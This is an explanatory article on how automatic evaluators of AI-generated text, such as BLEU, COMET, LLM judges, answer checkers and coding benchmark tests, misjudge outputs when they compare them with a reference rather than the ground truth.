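# How evaluators fail when they judge by a reference instead of the ground truth

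## What the evaluator sees and what it is meant to judge

Companies and researchers who build AI systems that write text have to evaluate that text repeatedly. They trust the judgments of human readers most, but these are slow and expensive to collect, so most routine evaluation is automatic. A program or a second AI model takes in an output and returns a score or a verdict of right or wrong. Many of these evaluators have no access to what makes the output right or wrong. They compare the output with a stand-in, usually an answer that somebody wrote beforehand, much as someone who doesn't know German might mark a German exam from an answer key.

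Much of the evidence on how this goes wrong comes from machine translation, because the yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) tests evaluators as well as translation systems. Translation also supplies a small example:

- Source: "Der Vorstand lehnte den Antrag am 3. Mai ab."
- Reference: "The board rejected the application on 3 May."
- Candidate A: "On May 3 the application was turned down by the board."
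- Candidate B: "The board accepted the application on 3 May."

The *source* is the text or data from which a system made its output. The *reference* stands in for the ground truth, and here it is one translator's English version. A *candidate* is an output that the evaluator judges. Candidate A is right but shares few phrases with the reference, while candidate B is wrong but differs from it by only one word.

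The *ground truth* is what makes A right and B wrong. For a translation, it is the meaning of the source. For an answer to a factual question, it is the facts, and for an AI agent's report that it has repaired a program, it is the state of the program. People who test evaluators often use the term for human scores instead. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025), a study of how to test translation metrics, the "ground truth" is a set of marks from professional translators. Such marks are good evidence about whether a translation is right, but the translators can still misjudge whether it matches the meaning of the German sentence.

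How much of the ground truth the source contains depends on the task. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) lists the source for each task: the documents for a summary, the image for a caption, the table for a text written from data, and the question plus some background knowledge for an answer. (It calls the source the "context" and the candidate the "hypothesis".) A bilingual reader needs only the German sentence to judge its translation. But the question "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" does not contain the answer, so a judge without a reference has to get it from somewhere else.

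It can also be unclear whether an evaluator's instructions ask if an answer is correct or if it matches the reference. These two questions can have different answers when the reference is wrong. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) study the second question. They count a verdict as correct if it follows the supplied reference, even when they have deliberately replaced that reference with a false answer and the verdict is therefore factually wrong.

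### The input arrangements

An evaluator of translations can receive the texts in three combinations.

| Inputs | Usual name | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reference and candidate | Reference-based metric | BLEU, ROUGE, chrF, BERTScore |
| Source, reference and candidate | Hybrid metric | COMET-22, MetricX-25 |
| Source and candidate | Quality estimation (QE) | COMETKiwi |

An *LLM judge* is a large language model prompted to grade a candidate. It can fit any row because the prompt's author chooses which texts to include.

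The sharpest objection to the top row comes from Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*. They start from the old distinction between fluency, which is whether a text reads naturally, and adequacy, which is whether it preserves the meaning of its source. Fluency is largely visible in the candidate alone, and candidate B is perfectly fluent. Adequacy depends on how the candidate relates to the source, so a metric that never receives the source can measure only agreement between two English sentences. The paper concludes that the source should be the authority and the reference should be supporting evidence. For judging adequacy, that seems right by definition. Whether it produces better scores in practice is an empirical question, and a reference may help a judge that reads the source badly.

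Google ran into the same issue when training MetricX, its family of learned metrics. It trained the 2024 version on examples in all three arrangements, but for the next version it dropped the examples without a source from the second stage of training. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the professional translators who gave the scores for that stage had worked from the source and had never seen a reference, so pairing their scores with a reference alone might have taught the model the wrong thing. Leaving those examples out did little harm to the model's scoring from references alone.

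### How each kind of evaluator arrives at a score

*N-gram metrics* count the n-grams, or runs of n words or characters, that the candidate shares with the reference. BLEU measures the share of the candidate's word n-grams, usually up to four words long, that also occur in the reference, and lowers the score of candidates that are too short. ROUGE, common for summaries, usually measures the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the candidate. chrF compares characters, so "reject" earns partial credit against "rejected". None of the three uses a model of meaning.

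*Learned metrics* are neural networks fitted to past human scores. COMET-22 turns the source, the reference and the candidate into embeddings, lists of numbers that encode something of what a text means, and uses them to predict the score a human rater would give. MetricX-25 makes a similar prediction with a language model, Gemma 3. Its developers replaced the model's output layer with one that returns a single number. They trained it first on 0–100 scores, mostly from non-experts, and then on a mixture of those and professional scores. They also added artificial bad translations, such as fluent sentences unrelated to the source, because the real data contained too few.

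QE systems are mostly learned metrics that don't use a reference. COMETKiwi, for instance, is trained on the same kind of data as COMET-22 but compares the candidate only with the source.

An LLM judge gets its instructions in words and writes out its score or verdict. The simplest version is one prompt that contains the texts and a scale. *Hy-MT3* (2026), from Tencent's Hunyuan team, describes a more elaborate version called TransRubric. The judge checks the candidate against a list of criteria, lists each fault with its type and severity, and then gives a score from 0 to 100, with or without a reference.

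### Two kinds of error, and how testers count them

An evaluator makes a *strict error* when it rejects candidate A or scores it too low, and a *lenient error* when it accepts candidate B or scores it too high. Most metrics return a number, which becomes a verdict only when somebody sets a cut-off. Raising the cut-off reduces lenient errors but increases strict ones. If a metric scores B above A, any cut-off that accepts A also accepts B.

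To know which errors an evaluator makes, testers need other judgments to compare with its own. In translation, the most respected come from *MQM* (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), in which professional translators mark every error in the candidate and how severe it is. A minor error generally subtracts one point and a major error five, according to *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025). Translating "lehnte ab" as "accepted" would presumably count as one major error, so B would get −5 and A would get 0. In a cheaper protocol, ESA, annotators also mark errors and their severity, but they set the overall score themselves on a slider from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect").

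Where both sides give verdicts, the plain rate of agreement can flatter a judge. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement two raters would reach by chance if each kept its own overall rate of acceptance. Suppose 90 of 100 translations are right. A judge that accepts all of them agrees with the truth 90 times, but p_e is also 0.90, so kappa is zero. A second judge rejects six of the ten wrong translations and four of the right ones. It agrees with the truth 92 times, only two more than the first judge, but its p_e is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so its kappa is about 0.56.

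When the metric and the humans both give scores, testers mostly use *rank correlation*, which depends only on order. Kendall's tau, for example, is the number of candidate pairs that the metric and the humans order the same way, minus the number they order oppositely, divided by the total number of pairs, so it ranges from −1 to 1. The alternative is Pearson's r, which also reflects how far apart the scores are, but it assumes a linear relation between the two scales, and a few extreme cases can distort it.

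The unit of comparison matters as much as the formula. A *segment-level* score belongs to one sentence or paragraph. A *system-level* score summarizes all the segments that one translation system produced, usually as an average, and is used to test whether the evaluator can tell better systems from worse ones. Random errors largely cancel in an average, so an evaluator can compare systems well even if it scores individual segments poorly. In Lavie and colleagues' WMT 2025 results for language pairs that had references, GPT-4.1, judging without references, was in the top group at the system level and the eighteenth group at the segment level. chrF was in the fourth group for systems and the second for segments. Averaging does not remove errors that always run in the same direction, so if one translation system habitually writes like candidate A, a metric that marks down unfamiliar wording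 will score the whole system too low.

### The least error that any judge can reach

Some mistakes come from a bad judge. Others would remain with a perfect one, because the texts it receives do not settle the matter.

Suppose a judge sees only the English reference above and a new candidate, "The board rejected the motion on 3 May." The candidate is acceptable if the German source used *den Antrag*, since *Antrag* on its own can mean either a motion or an application, but it is wrong if the source used *die Bewerbung*, a job application. The reference is a good translation in both cases. Because the judge sees the same texts each time, it gives the same verdict, which must be wrong in one of the cases. Choosing a verdict by coin toss would still be wrong half the time on average.

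The general form is short. Let x be everything the judge has to go on in a given case, and let η(x) be the probability that the candidate is right, given x. If the judge accepts, it errs with probability 1 − η(x). If it rejects, it errs with probability η(x). The best it can do is choose the smaller, and over all cases its error rate cannot fall below

average of min(η(x), 1 − η(x)).

Statisticians call this the Bayes error, and Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) note in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* that it can be read as the average uncertainty of the labels. If 70 in 100 cases with these two English texts came from *Antrag* and 30 from *Bewerbung*, then η is 0.7, and the best judge always accepts and is wrong 30 times in 100. The Bayes error is zero if η is always 0 or 1, and if η is always one half, even the best judge does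 no better than guessing.

If lenient and strict errors are equally bad, the best judge accepts when η is above one half and rejects when it is below, so its remaining errors are all lenient in the first case and all strict in the second. If a lenient error is nine times as bad as a strict one, the judge should accept only when η exceeds 0.9. It will then make fewer lenient errors but more errors in total.

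If the judge also sees the German sentence, the uncertainty in this example disappears, and η becomes 1 for *Antrag* and 0 for *Bewerbung*. An additional input can never raise the floor, because the best judge can ignore it, but an actual judge may do worse with it. Gain and colleagues distinguish source access, where a metric receives the source, from source grounding, where its score responds to the source as it should. The floor depends only on access.

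The judge's own knowledge belongs in x too. Suppose a language model had learned, from a press report in its training data, that a job applicant was turned away at this very board meeting. The model could then reject "motion" without seeing a word of German, so the report would lower the floor just as the source does. Knowing only that boards vote on motions more often than they consider job applicants would not lower it, because the formula already assumes that the best judge knows all such frequencies. Knowledge can also cause errors. Lee and colleagues found that judges often rejected a candidate that plainly matched the reference they were given when that reference contradicted what the model had learned.

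Disagreement among annotators can give a misleading estimate of η, such as 0.7 when seven people in ten call a candidate right. Ushio and colleagues give an example from image recognition. CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny pictures whose labels go back to the search terms people used to find the full-size originals. For a later version, CIFAR-10H, about fifty people labelled each shrunken test picture. The error floor computed from their disagreements was higher than the error rate an image-recognition model actually achieved, which is impossible for a true floor. The disagreements reflected how hard the small pictures were for people, and the model extracted more information from the same pixels.

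### Why evaluators use references all the same

If the source is the authority, the best judge would be a competent reader who sees it every time. Juraska and colleagues give the usual objection that new models appear monthly and human evaluation is too slow and expensive to keep up. References cost money too, and Ito and colleagues count this expense among the main reasons for trying to do without them. But a reference has to be paid for only once, and evaluators can then use it to score any number of systems, for years, at almost no further cost.

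Comparison with a fixed text is also repeatable. BLEU gives the same candidate the same score on every run, while human scores vary. When the Hunyuan team had ten professional annotators score 651 translations from 0 to 100, the ten scores for a single translation had a standard deviation of 15.57 points on average. The team's own LLM judge, run ten times, varied by 3.31. The comparison is a little unfair because it compares ten different people with one judge run ten times. A score can also be perfectly repeatable and still be wrong. Still, a developer who wants to know whether this week's version beats last week's has good reason to want a repeatable measure.

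The best argument for references is that they supply knowledge the evaluator may lack. Someone who knows no German can reject candidate B by looking at the reference, and a model that is weak in Estonian or organic chemistry can rely on the knowledge of whoever wrote the answer key. The 2025 WMT results give a rough measure of the benefit, because two teams entered the same kind of evaluator with and without references. With references, TASER, a judge built on OpenAI's o3 model, rose from 0.499 to 0.549 in segment-level agreement with human scores and from 0.833 to 0.846 at the system level. MetricX-25 gained less at the segment level, from 0.524 to 0.539, but more at the system level, from 0.681 to 0.727. Researchers disagree over whether references also bias the humans who see them.

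A year later the advantage was harder to find. In the 2026 results that *Hy-MT3* reproduces, Gemini 3.6 Flash, judging without references, reached 0.736 at the segment level and 0.924 at the system level, against 0.601 and 0.890 for chrF and 0.610 and 0.862 for COMET-22. Better judges surely explain part of the change, but the references had changed too. Professional translators wrote the 2025 references from scratch, whereas WMT (2026) announced that its references would come from corrected machine translations or synthetic generation. The figures do not separate the two causes because they include no judge that ran both with and without a reference.

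## Correct answers that the reference leaves out

A reference usually contains one correct answer or a short list of them. Many questions have others, and an evaluator that relies on the reference will mark those wrong. Candidate A in the German example meant the same as its reference, so a judge with good English could accept it. But a correct answer missing from the list differs in meaning from everything on it, so a judge can't tell that it is correct by comparing them more carefully.

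Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, measured the problem for short factual questions. Their examples include three kinds of gap:

- The right answer has changed. For "What is the largest city in Ohio?", the list has Cleveland, but Columbus is now larger.
- The list is more precise than the question requires. Asked where in Australia the comedy character Dame Edna Everage comes from, a system answered "Melbourne". The list has Moonee Ponds, a suburb of Melbourne.
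- The list covers only part of the question. One question asks where a river begins and where it ends, and the reference gives only the end.

A candidate answer can also be more specific than the reference, as when the reference gives only a year and the candidate gives the full date. Some questions also have many correct answers. If a question asks for a novel by George Eliot and the reference contains only *Middlemarch*, then *Silas Marner* is correct but missing from the reference.

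The Ohio question shows how a correct answer ends up with a mark of zero. A system replied, "The largest city in Ohio is Columbus." Exact match, the simplest grader, standardizes the text and looks for an identical entry in the list. It finds none, so the answer gets 0. Token F1, which gives partial credit for shared words, would award roughly a quarter of full credit against the entry "Cleveland, Ohio", but only for the word "Ohio". "The largest city in Ohio is Toledo" would earn just as much. An LLM judge has no trouble reading the sentence, but Ohio can have only one largest city, so Columbus looks like a rival to Cleveland, and the judge in the study also gave it 0. Its prompt told it to accept true alternative answers, but also to use only the evidence supplied, which was the list. (This list is wrong as well as incomplete, since it would accept Cleveland.)

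### How often it happens

In a pilot study, Feng and colleagues had two language models answer 300 questions from three public datasets. Human annotators labelled 180 of the answers, judging 115 correct and 26 wrong. Nearly all the rest were refusals. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, which accepts any answer that contains a reference, rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted two wrong ones.

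Exact match rejected some of the 48 answers because they were paraphrases, not because the lists had gaps. An audit found ten correct answers that it had rejected even though they meant the same as a reference. An LLM judge can recognize most paraphrases, so its errors give a better idea of what the lists lack. On 624 development answers, a judge that saw only the references made 66 strict errors and 5 lenient ones, and the strict errors occurred mostly where the references were incomplete. A match is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

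The team measured this using EVOUNA, a public collection of answers from five question-answering systems. Its labels record whether each answer agrees with the references. Two annotators fact-checked 400 answers, and the team weighted the results to represent a sample of 998. About 30% of the answers labeled incorrect were factually correct, while only about 4% of those labeled correct were wrong.

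These two rates give an error floor for a judge that learns only whether an answer matches the list and has no other knowledge. In the notation of the previous section, η is 0.96 for a match and 0.30 for a mismatch, so the best policy is to accept every match and reject every mismatch. If m is the share of answers that match, the judge's error rate is

0.04m + 0.30(1 − m).

The share of answers that match the reference depends on which systems are answering. If it is 70%, the floor is 0.028 + 0.090 = 0.118, or 28 lenient errors and 90 strict ones in every 1,000 answers. The floor is 17% if half the answers match and 6.6% if 90% do. The judge could avoid the strict errors by accepting every answer, but with η at 0.30 this is worthwhile only if a strict error is more than 7/3 times as bad as a lenient one.

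The share of mismatches that are correct answers missing from the list would probably rise above 30% as answering systems improve. If it ever passed one half, the best judge of this kind would accept mismatches too, and the reference would no longer affect any verdict.

### How one-sided errors can reverse a decision

Developers also use such marks to choose between methods, and Feng and colleagues examined one of these choices in detail. A language model can state how likely its answer is to be correct, but this raw confidence is often too high or too low, so developers try to correct it. A *Platt map* passes the raw confidence through an S-shaped curve fitted to labelled answers. An *isotonic map* fits a series of steps that never go down. The crudest rule, a constant, gives every answer the same probability. Developers keep the rule with the lowest *Brier score*, the average squared gap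 between the probability and the label, where the label is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Once in use, the system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise abstains.

To see what a wrong label does to this comparison, let rules a and b give one answer the probabilities p_a and p_b, and let ℓ be its label. The difference between their squared errors is

(p_a − ℓ)² − (p_b − ℓ)² = p_a² − p_b² − 2ℓ(p_a − p_b),

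because ℓ² cancels. A negative result favours rule a. Now work this out twice, once with the human label Y and once with the grader's score s, and subtract the first result from the second. The squares of the probabilities are the same both times, so they cancel as well:

shift = −2(p_a − p_b)(s − Y).

The average of this quantity over all answers is exactly how far the grader moves the comparison away from the human one.

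One correct answer in the pilot had a raw confidence of 1.00, which the isotonic map lowered to .72. Under the human label of 1, the squared error is 0.0784 for the isotonic map and 0 for raw confidence, so raw confidence does better. Exact match labelled the answer 0, which changes the squared errors to 0.5184 and 1, so the isotonic map does better by 0.4816. The isotonic map's squared error minus that of raw confidence therefore changes by −2 × (.72 − 1.00) × (0 − 1) = −0.56, as the formula predicts.

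A strict error always favours the rule that is less confident in the answer, and has no effect on the choice if both rules are equally confident. Exact match made only strict errors, so every error that affected the choice favoured the less confident rule. Of the 141 answers that humans had judged right or wrong, it accepted 67 (48%), although 82% were correct. The corrected rules had a further advantage because the researchers had fitted them to exact-match labels too, which lowered their confidences.

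Under exact match, the corrected rules beat raw confidence by 0.239 Brier points. Under human labels for the same answers, they were worse than raw confidence by 0.103, with a 95% interval from 0.033 to 0.166. The shift of 0.342 came entirely from the 48 rejected answers. The formula implies that the corrected rules were, on average, about 0.50 less confident than the model itself on those answers. At a threshold of 0.8, a system using these rules would abstain on most of the questions it could answer correctly, giving 57.4 fewer correct answers per 100 and only 7.8 fewer wrong ones.

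The formula holds for any grader because it is algebra, but it is less clear how often real errors are large enough to reverse a choice. When the researchers repeated the procedure on 255 new questions, exact match again preferred a corrected rule that was worse under human labels, but only by 0.017, with an interval from −0.031 to 0.060. The interval includes zero unless refusals count as failures. The rules differed little this time, so choosing the wrong one mattered less. LLM judges did better than exact match on the pilot, where they chose raw confidence, as the humans did. On the new questions, however, the judges that saw only references also chose a corrected rule.

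### FactForm

If matches are reliable and mismatches are not, a grader should accept answers that match the reference and look for more evidence about those that don't. Feng and colleagues built a grader called FactForm that does this.

1. A language model reads the question and writes up to three Wikipedia searches. A program keeps about 4,000 characters from the results.
2. The model condenses these passages into a short factual note, or reports that they don't settle the question. It never sees the candidate, so the candidate cannot influence the evidence.
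3. An LLM judge receives the question, the references, the note and the candidate, and fills in a form with fixed options. It records whether the candidate commits to one answer and whether that answer is equivalent to a reference, more specific, coarser, partial or different.
4. An equivalent or more specific answer scores 1, whatever the note contains. For the others, the note decides: 1 if it supports the answer and 0 if it contradicts it.
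5. If the note is silent, a coarser answer scores 0.85 and a partial one 0.6. For a different answer, the judge uses its own knowledge and gives 0.75 for correct, 0.5 for unsure or 0 for incorrect.
6. A false statement about the very thing asked cuts the score to a quarter. The final score is 90% this result and 10% the judge's overall estimate that a fact-checker would accept the answer.

A candidate that offers several answers without choosing one gets 0.25 at step 3, and one that gives no answer gets 0. The Columbus answer gives one city as its answer, it differs from every reference, and the note supports it, so it scores 1.00.

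The researchers tested FactForm on the 998 EVOUNA answers, after excluding every question they had used in development. The lenient error below is the average score given to wrong answers, and the strict error is how far the average score for correct answers falls below 1. All the LLM graders used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

| Grader | Lenient error | Strict error | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
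| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 | 0.416 |
| LLM judge, right or wrong | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 |
| LLM judge, score from 0 to 1 | 0.062 | 0.169 | 0.116 |
| LLM judge, five-point scale | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.116 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 |

FactForm's gain is all on the strict side. It rejects about half as many correct answers as the reference-only judges, but it is no better than any of them at catching wrong ones, and it is clearly worse than the judge that gives a plain verdict of right or wrong. (Exact match does much worse here than in the pilot, probably because many EVOUNA answers are full sentences.)

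The note explains only part of the improvement. Without it, FactForm's strict error rises to 0.115, which is lower than that of any reference-only judge. When the researchers gave the note to those judges, their strict errors fell to between 0.125 and 0.184. The form also seems to help on its own, perhaps because it makes the judge check whether an answer is coarser or partial before marking it wrong.

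Keeping a reference-only judge also makes sense in some settings. On answers that EVOUNA marks correct, the right-or-wrong judge had a lower average error than FactForm, 0.192 against 0.244. When a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra, was the judge, FactForm lost its advantage on the answers that all the LLM graders scored. Its average error was 0.071, against about 0.050 for the others, though the difference could be chance. FactForm also cost about four times as much per answer. Outside evidence can also mislead a judge. For example, a system answered 9 when asked which number on the Beaufort wind scale equates to a gale. The reference was 8, but FactForm accepted the wrong answer because the note loosely described gales as covering forces 8 and 9.

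### When the official answer is brief

Expert-written references can be incomplete because experts answer briefly. For *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) collected 876 questions about Korean fire-safety regulations from a government petition site, together with the National Fire Agency's official replies. They asked GPT-4o to mark language models' answers right or wrong by comparing them with those replies. To check the marks, two of the researchers rated GPT-4o's own answers using both the official replies and the relevant legal documents.

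The judge and the humans agreed on 88.3% of the answers. In 10.8% of cases the judge rejected an answer that the humans accepted, and in 0.9% it accepted one that they rejected. The judge wrongly rejected 15% of the answers that the humans accepted. Its verdicts would have given an accuracy of about 62% for a model that the humans scored at 72%.

Chae and colleagues report that the judge wrongly rejected answers mostly where the official reply was concise and the model gave more detail. In their example, someone asked whether any part of a vehicle ramp open to the outside air could go without a fire detector. The agency replied that the ramp might be exempt as a place where air flows in from outside, and advised the person to consult the local fire station. The model listed eight exemptions from the technical standard, including that one. The judge marked the answer wrong, but the human raters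 marked it right.

This example is less clear-cut than the question about Ohio. A list that also covers bathrooms and foundries doesn't quite tell the person what applies to the ramp, and a strict human might have agreed with the judge. The paper also gives an opposite explanation, that the judge rejects answers that are consistent with the official reply but less specific. Both explanations can be true, because the judge's instructions required an answer "sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer", which made the official reply the standard for how much to include.

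### Answer checkers that train models

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a common way to train models to reason, a model attempts each problem several times. A checker compares each final answer with an answer key and rewards the matches, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. For mathematics, the key is typically a single value. People can write the same value in many ways, and a checker built from hand-written rules recognizes only some of them. If the key has 90° and the model correctly answers 0.5π, the checker might reject the answer because it is written in a different form.

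In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular checkers of this kind. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average. They rejected 22% on the hardest of four mathematics datasets and more than 40% on general science questions. They also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, because those models solve harder problems whose answers take more complicated forms. GPT-4o supplied the labels for this comparison, and it agreed closely with humans on a sample of 1,000.

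Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, started from the rejected answers instead. Of 226,000 responses that one checker had marked wrong, 38.5% were judged correct by both of two language models. This is a share of rejections, so it can be compared with EVOUNA's 30% but not with the 14%. A manual check of 200 of the responses judged correct found one mistake. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the reference answer or the response, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

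Checkers reject some correct answers because of how they are written. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote answers from answer keys without changing their meaning, so any rejection was an error. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For one widely used checker in its default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. It would accept an expression but reject it with a full stop added. Two settings of the same software disagreed on about half of the rewrites, so two developers could report quite different scores for one model without knowing why.

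*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a case in which researchers collected a model's supposedly wrong answers to use as false labels. Of these, 16.4% were correct but had been marked wrong because the key was incomplete or the checker had missed an equivalent answer. Gupta and Joshi find that rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, while language models used as checkers tend to accept wrong ones, with exceptions.

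How much the false rejections hurt training is disputed, but they can certainly waste effort. The training method in these studies compares a model's attempts at the same problem with one another, so if the checker rejects all of them, the model learns nothing from that problem. Early in one of Xu and colleagues' training runs, the checker rejected every attempt on 50% of problems, although only about 35% had no correct attempt. Huang and colleagues raised a model's average score on mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3 by having a small language model recheck the rejected answers.

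By contrast, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports coding experiments with random errors added to the rewards. When the checker accepted 5% of wrong solutions, the best reward during training was 0.892 if it also rejected 5% of correct solutions and 0.896 if it rejected half of them. The best reward fell to 0.781 only when both error rates reached 50%. These figures come from essentially one run per setting, but Gupta and Joshi also conclude in their survey that random errors mostly slow learning.

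The two results are compatible because real checkers do not reject at random. A correct solution that fails by chance may pass at the next attempt, but an answer in an unrecognized form fails every time. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports a similar result for wrong answers that a checker accepts. Accepting errors on only one side of the right value did more damage than accepting them on both sides, even though the one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. As with the choice between confidence rules, the average error rate does not predict the harm. A model can presumably learn to leave out a full stop with little harm, but if the key lacks a correct answer altogether, the model can earn the reward only by giving the key's answer instead.

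### Tests that reject working code

For a programming task, the reference is often a set of tests. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified, for example, contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the unfixed code, and it passes if its fix satisfies tests it cannot see. Those tests came with a human programmer's fix, so they may check for details of that fix that are not in the description.

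OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8%, they checked for functions that the description did not specify.

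One problem asks for a diagram tool to take account of type hints in Python code. The human programmer's solution added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name but the description doesn't mention. A model that repairs the tool correctly but gives its function another name fails before the tests check what the repair does. In another problem, the original repair fixed three faults and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one.

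OpenAI audited problems that a model had trouble with, and faulty tests are one cause of such trouble, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The faulty tests affect about 82 of the 500 problems, or roughly one in six. That still matters a great deal near the top of the scale, where the best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. A model that wrote correct code for every problem might not have scored much higher.

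Strict tests can also reward a model for having seen the reference. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter, which the task description doesn't specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. An equally capable model without that memory would probably have failed.

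OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks are broken. Overly strict tests and missing requirements are again among the main causes, although some of the broken tasks let incomplete repairs pass. Both benchmarks took their tests from the histories of real projects, where programmers had written them to check one particular change, often after long discussions that the model never sees.

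## Correct wording that differs from the reference

An evaluator can also mark down an output for using different words from the reference, even when the two agree on every fact. Candidate A in the German example, "On May 3 the application was turned down by the board", means the same as the reference, "The board rejected the application on 3 May." Candidate B has "accepted" instead of "rejected" and means the opposite, yet the usual word-matching metrics all score B higher than A.

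### The penalty in numbers

Without capitals and punctuation, the reference has 8 words, A has 11 and B has 8. Each candidate shares 7 words with the reference. Precision is the share of the candidate's words that match, recall is the share of the reference's words that match, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

F1 = 2 × matches / (words in candidate + words in reference).

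This gives A 14/19 and B 14/16. A scores lower only because "was turned down by" has more words than "rejected". The gap widens when a metric counts pairs of neighbouring words. Only two of A's ten pairs, "the application" and "the board", also occur in the reference. B has five of the reference's seven pairs.

| Measure | A (right) | B (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Single words, F1 | 14/19 = 0.74 | 7/8 = 0.88 |
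| Word pairs, F1 | 4/17 = 0.24 | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| ROUGE-L, F1 | 4/19 = 0.21 | 7/8 = 0.88 |
| BLEU | 0 | 0.59 |

ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that two texts have in the same order, with gaps allowed. That series is seven words long for B and two for A. BLEU multiplies the precisions for single words, pairs, triples and runs of four, and takes the fourth root. A shares no run of three words with the reference, so its BLEU is zero, while B gets (7/8 × 5/7 × 3/6 × 2/5)^(1/4) = 0.59. Developers normally compute BLEU over a whole test set, where such zeros are rare, but A would still contribute no matching runs of three or four words.

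### What embeddings and training change

BERTScore uses a language model to give each word an embedding that reflects the sentence around it. It then pairs each word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities. "Turned down" can then get credit for matching "rejected", though "accepted" may get some too, and word order matters much less. A learned metric such as COMET can handle rewording better, because it is trained on human scores that reflect which differences in wording readers don't mind. Both metrics still use the reference as an input, so changing the reference can change a candidate's score.

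Zouhar and Bojar (2024), in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, scored one Czech machine translation of "Three Scottish students named among Europe's best" against 13 good references. BLEU ranged from 10 to 100. The 2020 version of COMET ranged from 78 to 131, even though it also uses the English source. Twelve of the references gave COMET scores of at least 114, so small changes of wording had little effect. The score of 78 came from the best translation of the 13, which reordered the whole sentence to roughly "To the European elite now also belong three Scottish students".

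### How far human summaries differ

Translators have to convey the same content, but people who write summaries also choose what to include, so their texts can differ more. Reference-based metrics are still standard for summaries. *References Matter* (2025) surveyed summarization papers from three conferences in 2023 and 2024 and found that 79% used ROUGE, one such metric.

The study then measured how much such scores depend on whose summary is the reference, using three datasets with several human summaries per text. SummEval has 100 news articles with 11 summaries each, GUMSum has 48 texts from 12 genres with 5 summaries per text, and DUC2004 has 489 news articles, mostly with 4 summaries of at most 75 characters.

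The researchers first scored each human summary against the others for the same text. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average ROUGE-L was 28.5 on SummEval, 27.5 on GUMSum and 24.9 on DUC2004. Three students rated the GUMSum human summaries on four criteria, and the averages were between 4.22 and 4.70 out of 5, so poor writing does not explain the low scores, at least on that dataset.

The scores also varied widely. On SummEval, the best and worst human summaries of an article differed by about 35 points of ROUGE-1, which counts single words. The outputs of summarization systems differed by less than 20 points, and those of four recent LLMs by much less. The comparison isn't exact, because each human summary was scored against ten references and each system output against eleven. One of the eleven human summaries was copied from the highlights on a news site, which may have widened the human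 range. But the system range covered 20 texts instead of 11, which would normally make it wider.

Averaging over many articles might remove this variation. To test this, the researchers ranked the systems 100 times, each time using one randomly chosen human summary per article. They compared the rankings with one another using Kendall's tau.

| Metric | SummEval (20 systems) | GUMSum (4 systems) | DUC2004 (4 systems) |
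|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| METEOR (also matches synonyms) | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| BLEURT (a learned metric) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

A tau of 0.38 means that two rankings agree on 69% of the pairs of systems, and 0.86 means that they agree on 93%. With BLEU, another equally valid set of references would therefore reverse the order of nearly a third of the pairs on SummEval. *References Matter* recommends model-based metrics wherever there is only one reference. The BLEURT results on SummEval and GUMSum support that advice, but BERTScore was the least stable of these six metrics on GUMSum and DUC2004. However, four systems form only six pairs, so reversing one pair changes tau by 0.33.

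Rankings became more stable with more references. On SummEval, when each summary's ROUGE score was its best score against any reference, ROUGE needed five to ten references per article to match the stability of BERTScore with one. Averaging the scores across references worked better. Part of the gain from adding references is automatic, because any two sets of ten references drawn from the same eleven share at least nine.

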